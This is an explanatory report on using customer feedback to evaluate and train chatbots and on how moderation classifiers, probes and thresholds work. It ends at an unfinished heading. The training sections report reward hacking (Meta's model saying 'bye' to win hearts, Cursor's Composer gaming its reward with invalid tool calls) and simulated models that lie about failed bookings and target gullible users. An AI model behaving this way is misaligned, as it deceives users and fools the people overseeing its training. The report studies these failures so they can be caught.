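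Suppose Brackwell's assistant tells a customer that a frying pan is safe in the dishwasher, and the coating peels off. She returns to the chat, presses thumbs-down and chooses "Inaccurate". She writes in the comment box that the pan is ruined, gives her order number and asks someone to phone her.

The application stores the vote with the identifier of the answer's trace. It should also record what the button referred to, because people in the eBay tests disagreed about whether the thumbs buttons under a single generated item applied to that item or to the whole feature.

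Software replaces the order and phone numbers in the comment with placeholders before quality reviewers see it. Customer service still needs the originals to call the customer back, so Brackwell stores them separately, with tighter access. The software also needs to replace personal data in the trace, because the customer may have given her address earlier in the conversation.

If a customer presses "Send" twice, Brackwell keeps one record. When different customers report the same problem, such as thirty ruined pans, the system should group their complaints without deleting any. Obvious spam can be deleted, but a labelled sample is worth keeping to improve the filter. The labelling guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a project in which volunteers wrote and rated chatbot conversations, tell people not to skip a label just because a reply is spam.

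The preset reason a user selects is a first guess at the complaint's category, and software can check it against the user's comment. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) compared how well crowdworkers, fixed language patterns and ChatGPT classified user feedback. The best ChatGPT set-up beat both groups of crowdworkers on complaints about performance, but the methods did not differ significantly on security. Brackwell should therefore test its classifier on each category separately.

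The classifier also has to separate faults from personal preferences. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide which pieces of negative feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone asking the same question. The model accepted 47.9%, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them.

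The false claim about the pan goes to the team that maintains product information, and the request for a call goes to customer service. A complaint that mentions an injury would need to be escalated.

A thumbs-down shows that the customer was unhappy, but a reviewer still has to compare the answer with the manufacturer's instructions before labelling it. The OpenAssistant guidelines put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. Under them, labellers should research the facts, set aside their personal beliefs and skip any reply whose accuracy they cannot determine. The finished record contains the trace, the cleaned comment, the category, the reviewer's verdict and the evidence for it. Brackwell can then add the question to its regression set.

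### How often users vote or comment

Few companies publish voting rates. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports early figures for a public Meta chatbot. Users voted on 4.8% of its messages, and 19% of conversations contained at least one vote. About 1% of messages received a thumbs-down for making no sense, compared with 0.1% for inappropriate content.

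Professional users may vote much less. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. A random sample of 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations and voted on 0.6% of turns.

Far more people comment on an answer in their next message, and researchers have tried to collect these comments automatically. In an early attempt, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, started with 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. After removing those that were offensive or not in English, they had 223, of which 77 contained feedback. They counted 101 cases:

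| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining it | 13 |
| Praised or thanked the chatbot | 9 |

Complaints outnumber praise because a correction may get the user a better answer, while thanks gain nothing.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five types but labelled every message after the first. They added conversations from WildChat, whose users received free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their logs. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 165 of 179 follow-up messages counted as feedback. Their LMSYS figures can't show how common feedback is, because they reused conversations in which the earlier team had already found some.

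The published frequencies differ enormously:

| Source | What the researchers counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot, 2023 | Votes | 4.8% of messages |
| Nam and colleagues | Votes | 0.6% of turns |
| Nam and colleagues | Messages with positive or negative sentiment, found by software | About 8% of turns |
| WildFeedback, cited by Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with written feedback, found by software | Under 4% of 1.02 million |
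| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Conversations with written feedback, found by hand | 35% of 223 |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages with feedback, labelled by hand | 92% of 179 |

Much of the difference comes from how studies define feedback. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback because the first answer did not fully satisfy the user. Software that looks for sentiment would probably treat it as neutral. Rates also depend on which conversations studies count. All the conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled had at least one follow-up message, compared with only about a third of those in the full LMSYS collection. A company that wants to compare its own rate with a published one has to use the same definition and count the same kind of conversations.

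### How well software finds feedback in conversations

In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a language model to find the user feedback they had labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. They then ran it on the rest of the collection and extracted about 174,000 examples. At the same precision, about 75,000 would match a human label. The researchers considered many of the false alarms debatable, such as a follow-up question that may have pointed to a gap in the answer.

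Liu and colleagues used a newer model to compare the 2024 prompt with their own on their fully labelled conversations. Their prompt found 36% of the feedback, up from 27% with the 2024 prompt, but precision fell from 76% to 61%.

Nam and colleagues took a simpler approach and measured only the sentiment of each message. At first, their software often classified pasted error messages as complaints, so they added a step that separated the developer's own words from the error log. With this step, 85% of the software's negative labels and 69% of its positive labels matched human judgement.

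The software's label also matched for only 75% of the messages it called neutral. Since it called about three quarters of all turns neutral, it may have missed sentiment in almost a fifth of all turns, more than twice as many turns as it found sentiment in. This is a rough estimate from 50 messages, but it suggests the method is better for finding examples to read than for measuring satisfaction. Developers with more negative messages were slightly less likely to return in the following weeks, but the correlation of 0.15 was too weak to predict what any one person would do.

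In these studies, outsiders decided whether a message sounded dissatisfied. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) instead used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers they found unsatisfactory. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. The researchers tested how well software could identify those messages, using a score that roughly averages precision over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best methods reached about 33%.

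Context sometimes made the results worse. GPT-5.1 scored 26% when given only the user's message and 20% when also given the preceding answer. In one case, it apparently mistook an ordinary change of topic for dissatisfaction. Some other methods improved when they could compare the message with the user's previous one. For example, a curt "SHORTER" is easier to recognise as a complaint when it follows a full request. The collection is small, but the low scores suggest that many dissatisfied users don't show it in what they write.

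Positive feedback can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused, and some did so to encourage it to go further.

Leaving out ambiguous reactions can reduce such errors. The prompts in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) limit scoring to clear verdicts on the result, which excludes silence, sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which turns coding conversations into test cases, counts gratitude only if it clearly refers to the usefulness of the answer. Such rules should raise precision, but they also discard many real complaints.

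### Paid annotators and how far they agree

Companies also pay people to judge answers, including those that nobody voted on. At Meta, three crowdworkers judged each sampled message, and the majority decided its rating. They rated 82.5% of the messages without votes as good. They rated messages that users had liked as good more often than other messages, and messages that users had disliked much less often, so the votes were informative about quality.

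Some answers need an expert to check them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked annotators to check 110 revised answers to difficult questions, many about programming or mathematics, and the annotators set aside 16 because they did not know the subject well enough.

Before trusting labels, a team usually has two people label the same items independently and measures how often they agree. Simple agreement can mislead, since two people who both answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

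κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two Brackwell reviewers check the same 200 answers for false statements:

| | Reviewer B: false | Reviewer B: not false |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: false** | 30 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A: not false** | 20 | 140 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. Reviewer A marks 20% of the answers as false and reviewer B marks 25%. By chance, both would say "false" for 5% of answers (0.20 × 0.25) and "not false" for 60% (0.80 × 0.75), so chance agreement is 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

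The gap between overall agreement and kappa grows when problems are rare. If two reviewers each find threats in six of 200 conversations, but only two of those conversations are the same, their overall agreement is 96% and their kappa is about 0.31. They agree on which conversations contain threats much less than the 96% suggests.

Researchers often describe agreement scores between about 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial. Nam and colleagues reached 0.72 for sentiment. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 for deciding whether a message contained feedback, and 0.60 when they also had to choose its type. Judging whether a user was satisfied can be much harder. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of a large study of ChatGPT use, human annotators reached only 0.13 on the quality of interactions. Labels with so little agreement are a poor standard for testing software.

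Two reviewers can agree on a label and both be wrong, since they can overlook the same false statement. Low agreement can still cast doubt on a result, as the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues shows. They had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. But in cases where only the revision based on the complaint had worked, an automated grader rated that revision as better just 34% of the time.

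This would mean that users notice faults that automated graders miss. But another automated grader had judged which revisions fixed the problem, and its agreement with human annotators on real conversations was 0.24. The evidence is stronger for errors that the researchers planted, where agreement was 0.81. In that test, the grader preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for a smaller one. However, a language model with information about the error wrote the complaints. Until someone repeats the test with more reliable labels for real complaints, Brackwell should not let an automated grader dismiss a customer's complaint without a person reading it.

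## Experiments on training models from user feedback

Training on user votes changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Votes on questions about kettles may therefore change answers on unrelated subjects, and nobody can check for this by reading the weights. Deleting an outdated page, rewording the system prompt or adding a case to the regression set leaves the model unchanged, and staff can read these changes before release and undo them one at a time.

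Developers can also use feedback to decide which outputs to show. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a filter that Parth Thakkar found in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. The score probably estimated how likely the programmer was to accept the suggestion, although this is a guess. Such a filter does not improve the suggestions themselves.

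### A reward model that predicts approval

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using a score, or reward, for every answer it produces during training. Users cannot vote on all of these answers, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict their votes.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models at Meta using the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to answers. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a small language model to estimate the chance of a heart from the answer and up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts were 100 times as common in these examples as in real use, the estimates are more useful for comparing answers than as literal probabilities. Answers without hearts counted as negative examples,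 though many satisfied users presumably press nothing.

The chat model then wrote four answers to each request, and training reinforced the highest-scoring one. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from its starting point. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' comparisons, scored helpfulness and safety.

A reward model can also help evaluate a chatbot before release. Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared the scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, although none of the ten versions had been trained to raise the score, so Meta could use the score to spot an unpopular version.

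### Learning directly from good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't use a separate reward model. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues named the method after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. An earlier method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs pairs of answers to the same request with one marked as better. KTO needs only single answers labelled good or bad, as thumbs votes do.

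Let p be the probability that the model in training gives a particular answer, and p₀ the probability that the original model gives it. KTO calculates

r = ln(p / p₀)

and then a value v for each labelled answer:

good answer: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

bad answer: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D for a good answer and λ_U for a bad one.

| Term | What it does |
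|---|---|
| r, the implied reward | Measures how much more likely the answer has become; zero means no change |
| z₀, the reference point | Estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the original |
| σ, the logistic function | Turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5 |
| β | Sets how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from z₀; 0.1 is a common choice |
| λ_D and λ_U | Set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) examples count |

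Suppose a customer gives a thumbs-up to a correct answer, with both λ weights at 1 and β at 0.1. Before training, r and z₀ are zero, so v is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If training raises r to 10 while z₀ stays near zero, v rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.27. If z₀ also rises to 10, the loss returns to 0.5, so a change that shifts all the model's answers equally doesn't lower the loss. For a thumbs-down, the signs reverse, so the loss falls as the answer becomes less likely.

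The logistic curve is nearly flat at both ends, so examples with an extreme r hardly affect training. This limits the damage from mistaken votes, because a "good" label on an answer that training has made very unlikely may be wrong. But Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can also ignore difficult but correct examples, which could include a rare, accurate complaint.

They recommend giving good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. For Brackwell's invented day of 95 positive and 50 negative votes, if the weight on each bad example (λ_U) is 1, the weight on each good example (λ_D) should be between 0.53 and 0.79. This adjusts for the unequal number of positive and negative votes, but not for differences between customers who vote and those who don't. Where avoiding harm matters most, they suggest giving bad examples more total weight.

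In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 40% to 53.5%. A model with 7 billion weights still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. These results show that good/bad labels can be enough to train a model. However, all the labels came from public research datasets, so the tests don't show whether votes in a live product are reliable.

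### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chat model with 70 billion parameters. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changed only the weight for predicted hearts. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight for hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
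|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

After the training, users gave the two new versions 9.7% and 28% more hearts. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This gain in approval came at the expense of other goals. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. Their tone became more cheerful, and they asked about half as many follow-up questions.

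The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version began to end conversations before users had finished, and it answered a series of unintelligible messages with repeated goodbyes. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to offset those low scores.

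The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger than for the 9.7% increase. Meta assigned users at random but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent, although one user's reactions are likely to be similar. If that similarity raised the variance by only about 17%, the 9.7% increase would no longer be significant, while the 28% increase would remain significant even if the variance rose ninefold.

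More heart reactions do not necessarily mean better service. New users who gave hearts more often were more likely to be active in their second week, but people who already enjoy a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to keep using it. The live test measured the same reaction that the training had rewarded, so it was a weak test of whether the answers improved.

### Coding assistants

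Programmers give feedback as they work, by accepting or ignoring suggested code. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used this to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

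0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the suggestion has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The training method requires user reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions throughout the day. Releasing each version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming equal use, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions rather than more useful code. Their report does not describe a randomised comparison.

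A rejection can be hard to recognise. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this training that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore record a rejection even if the programmer was still reading the suggestion or had stepped away.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release a retrained version every five hours, after testing it. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Without sample sizes or margins of error, readers cannot tell how certain these small improvements are.

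Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model began making such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward.

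### Simulated users who could be swayed

Before these product results appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to study how badly such training could go wrong in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it with KTO on simulated ratings of its latest answers. One language model wrote the users' situations, and others played the users and rated the replies.

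In the four kinds of conversation, users asked for support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on a risky action, or answers to political questions. The researchers designed the ratings to reward some bad answers. For example, a user who wanted to take drugs approved when the chatbot encouraged them. In the booking conversations, the booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot mentioned an error.

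Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, and it reported failed bookings as successful. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal-support conversations easy to sway. These users had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving the rest appropriate advice. A large majority of sensible users does not protect the minority, because a model maximises its total reward by treating the two groups differently.

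Neither of the two main remedies was reliable. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the trained model stopped lying about success and instead discouraged users from booking at all.

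The public tests often missed the problem because their prompts lacked the cues that triggered it. Reading live conversations would work better, but only if the sample were large or well targeted. Suppose 1% of a general chatbot's conversations concern personal problems, and 2% of those involve an easily swayed user. Then one conversation in 5,000 would be at risk, and a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing at least one.

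Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they describe their risky-action set-up as unrealistic. They assumed that some people would consistently approve of harmful answers and used no separate reward for helpfulness. The experiments therefore show what training can produce under those conditions, but not how often it would happen in a product. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human evaluations learned to mislead the evaluators about whether answers were correct.

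Later product results confirm some of these findings. Meta's farewells and Composer's broken tool calls show that models also exploit gaps in feedback from real users, though the behaviour was far milder. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that sycophancy can also reach the public. None of these cases shows a model singling out vulnerable people, but Meta's test would probably have missed such behaviour because it compared average scores and reactions by type of use.

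### Whether users prefer sycophantic answers

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophantic replies on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people had judged them at fault, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

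Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, participants who used the supportive chatbot were also more willing to use it again, felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. User votes collected at that point would therefore favor replies that made people less likely to apologize. However, the study had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism.

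In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also tested a model's ordinary behaviour, with no extra instructions, alongside versions told to put accuracy first, agree gently or agree strongly. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly agreeable version 9%. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale, averaging 3.76 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The two agreeable versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one on respect, trust or satisfaction.

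A company that relied on these satisfaction ratings could have missed a fall in accuracy from 60% to 9%. The participants discussed different questions from those in the benchmark, so they did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accurate version's tone may also have put them off. In a separate writing task with 198 people, an automated grader rated the emails produced with the four versions as similar in quality.

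An even larger experiment found that people can benefit from a sycophantic adviser. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to a more sycophantic one. Most of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised (62%) supported the user's leaning, but talking to it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy on questions with a correct answer. Most of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result (82%) expected people to move further apart.

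With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and choices no longer moved significantly closer together. Users also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

The three studies are consistent if ordinary chatbots are already about as agreeable as most people want. Users would then rate a more candid version lower, but a more flattering one no higher. Training on their ratings would hinder attempts to make a chatbot more candid, even if it did not make the average answer more flattering. Candour can matter a good deal. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of the mistaken beliefs of novices working on problems.

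These results are averages over short sessions in which people rated a few fixed chatbots. Reinforcement learning searches through many possible answers for those that score best, and the model can learn to treat different users differently, so training may produce forms of flattery that none of these experiments tested.

### Should approval be a training target?

Supporters of training on user feedback argue that real users provide information developers cannot get elsewhere. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Han and colleagues add that paid annotators follow guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Critics would use users' approval to find faults but keep it out of the training reward. Cheng and colleagues want developers to train for more than users' immediate satisfaction, and Williams and colleagues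 urge caution with any feedback that a model can manipulate.

Meta's correlation of 0.95 is good evidence that reactions help predict future reactions, but not that they predict anything else. It supports using the reward model to compare versions that haven't been trained to score well on it. The aggressive version's 16% loss of helpfulness supports the critics, since the same score became a poorer guide once the model had trained on it. The critics' alternative also has limits, because in Naveed and Fain's experiment approval would have been a poor way to diagnose the loss of accuracy, even without any training on ratings.

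Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but argue that it also makes the hacking easier to detect. Real users are trying to get something done, so they notice when a model exploits the reward instead of helping them, and each attempt becomes a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where faulty code often fails soon after someone accepts it, but less so for personal advice. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described chatbots that merely echoed their views as "objective" or "fair".

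Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether users can check an answer before they judge it. The case for training on their behaviour is fairly strong when they can, as with an edit that survives in working code, provided that the developer watches for loopholes. The simulations are a more relevant warning for answers that users cannot check, because the failed bookings closely resemble a case in which a Brackwell assistant tells a customer that her refund has started when the refund tool has returned an error.

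A more direct test would be whether independent reviewers found live answers more accurate after training, but the Meta and Cursor accounts do not report this. Brackwell could run such a test by having staff check a random sample of answers from the old and new models against its policies and order records. It should also wait before using a vote as a label, because the customer with the six-week-old kettle might well have pressed thumbs-up before the returns desk turned her down.

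## How moderation classifiers work and how they score on labelled data

User feedback misses much prohibited content, so companies also screen conversations with moderation classifiers. What a classifier flags depends first on the written policy it implements.

### From a written policy to a threshold

Suppose Brackwell's policy forbids threats against delivery drivers. Two people applying that rule would soon disagree. One might count "I'll kill him if he's late again" as a threat and the other as a figure of speech, and neither would know whether the rule covers a customer's report that a neighbour threatened the driver.

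*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI handled borderline cases in an early moderation model. The team started with five categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided the first three into levels. For violence, the levels were extremely graphic content, threats or support for violence, and neutral depictions, which the policy allowed. The levels reduced disagreement among labellers. The team met regularly to discuss borderline cases and added its decisions to the labelling instructions.

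The policy behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open model that screens users' requests, is much more detailed, with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories. The model's developers had language models write most of the training examples from the policy. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, so that the classifier could not rely on alarming words.

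Real examples are harder to collect because violations are rare. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm, so a random 10,000 would contain about four. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of live traffic, and people labelled some items chosen at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The team retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process.

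In a test of this method, about 40% of the chosen items contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Self-harm content appeared in 1.85% of the chosen items and 0.09% of the random sample. Random items are still necessary, because a kind of harm that the classifier confidently scores as safe will appear only among them.

For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked the labels on ten items that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. They didn't use a random sample because violations are rare, which makes simple agreement look misleadingly high. The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and compared its predictions with the labels in the other half. If more than 30% of the mismatched labels they checked were wrong, people relabelled all the mismatched items.

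The last step is to choose a threshold for each category. Brackwell would score labelled conversations that it had kept out of training and compare several thresholds. In this invented example, ten of a day's 10,000 conversations contain a threat:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Threats missed per day | Conversations flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 3% | 0.5 | 309 |
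| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 1 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.1% | 3 | 17 |

If reviewers can read 120 conversations a day, 0.5 is the lowest threshold in the table that they can manage. Brackwell should not block messages automatically even at 0.8, because ten of the 17 flagged conversations are harmless. It could use one threshold for review and a higher one for blocking.

Thresholds can also differ by category and by whether the user or the model wrote the text. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends favouring recall for high-risk categories and avoiding false alarms where most requests are legitimate. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 for users' requests and 0.8 for the model's answers.

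A score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of a violation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found all of them overconfident. A simple rescaling of the scores cut the error in their confidence to between a third and a sixth of its original size. This makes thresholds easier to interpret, but it did not change which items each model flagged.

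### Techniques for checking content

The simplest technique is to calculate a short fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and look it up in a list of hashes of prohibited files, such as known images of child abuse. An ordinary hash matches only exact copies, while a perceptual hash also matches resized or recompressed versions of an image. Matching cannot recognise new material, so it is of little use for chat, where almost every message is new.

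A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can therefore judge messages it has never seen. OpenAI's 2022 model was a small language model with a separate output for each category. Many newer classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, write their verdict as text. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, turn such a verdict into a score. Their model's first token (a word or part of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe", and before choosing, the model gives each option a number z. The probability of "unsafe" is then:

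p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

If the logit z is 0.4 higher for "unsafe" than for "safe", the probability p of "unsafe" is about 0.6, so the classifier flags the message at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. *OpenGuardrails* lets a deployer choose the threshold and the active categories for each request. For example, a creative-writing site could turn off the check for political content, while a bank could keep a strict check for data leaks. Changing what a category covers usually requires relabelling examples and retraining the classifier.

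A language model can avoid the retraining by reading the policy each time it checks a message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing and returns a label. If Brackwell decides to protect warehouse staff as well as drivers, it can edit the policy, and the change applies from the next message.

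OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a hard test in which the model received several policies at once and had to give the right label for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of items, the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2% and an internal OpenAI model called Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these figures, because one wrong label fails the whole item. With five policies, for example, a model that was right about each one 85% of the time would get all five right on about 44% of items if its errors were independent.

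OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that reasoning takes too much time and computing power to apply to everything. It uses smaller classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs the check in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

Probes need much less computation because they reuse work the chatbot has already done. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The probe in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group, takes activations from an early, a middle and a late layer. After every token, it updates its scores for seven kinds of harmful request, a safe request, an unsafe answer and a made-up claim.

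Such a probe is hard to train because most labels apply to a whole answer, and an unsafe answer may begin with a harmless paragraph. The Ant Group team gives more weight to the tokens with the highest risk scores. These tokens are usually in the harmful passage if the answer is unsafe. If the answer is safe, they are false alarms that training should remove. Early in training, when the scores carry little information, the team weights all tokens equally.

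SingProbe adds less than 0.5% overhead to running the chatbot. *PGuard* (2026), a similar system from Alibaba, adds between 0.82% and 2.26% on a large model, and a deployer can set it to record a problem, interrupt the answer or redirect it. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so the Ant Group team had to adapt theirs separately to 29 open models. Brackwell could not build one for a model it can use only through a provider's service.

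Probes can also react to a single word. In an example from *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a user asked for synonyms for "happy" to "murder" in an essay. One chatbot answered normally, but a probe reading its activations flagged the request. Another chatbot refused, and the probe wrongly flagged the request there too.

Two-stage systems combine a check that uses little computation with a better one. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons increased computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a replacement in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which sees the request and the answer together. The verdict combines the results of both. This system adds about 1% to computation.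 In a month of use with one model, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate 87% lower than the first version's.

The probe can have a low threshold because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal, but any harm it misses never reaches the second stage.

| Technique | Delay and cost | Changing the policy | Stopping a partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching known files | Very low | Add or remove fingerprints | No, it checks finished files |
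| Trained classifier | Moderate; a separate model has to run | New threshold at once, new definition after retraining | Only if it runs repeatedly or was built for streaming |
| Model that reads the policy | High | Edit the text | Usually too slow |
| Probe | About 0.5% to 2% extra computing | Retrain the probe | Yes, after any token |
| Two-stage system | About 1% extra computing at Anthropic | Depends on both parts | Yes, if the first stage runs during the answer and the second is fast enough |

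A separate classifier adds a delay that varies with its size. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) measured 41 milliseconds per item for a Llama Guard model with 1 billion parameters and 418 milliseconds for WildGuard, which has 7 billion. A customer would barely notice either delay once, but it becomes a problem if the classifier has to run after every sentence.

### OpenAI's free moderation model

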